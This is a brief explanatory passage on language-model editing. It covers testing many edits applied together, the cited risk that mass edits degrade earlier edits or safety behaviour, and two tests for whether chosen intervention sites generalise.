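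An edit that passes all of these tests may still cause problems when combined with other edits. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that repeated or large-scale editing can degrade earlier edits, weaken safety-related behaviour and even make a model collapse. An engineer planning 500 edits therefore needs to test the model with all 500 applied.

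An engineer who also wants to know whether the site was a good choice can use two tests from *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026). The first checks whether a complete intervention works on new inputs, and the second checks whether the same sites work after the strengths are refitted. If only the refitted version works, the sites may be reusable even though the original edit was too specific. Wang and Veitch's results suggest also refitting at random sites, since those may work just as well.
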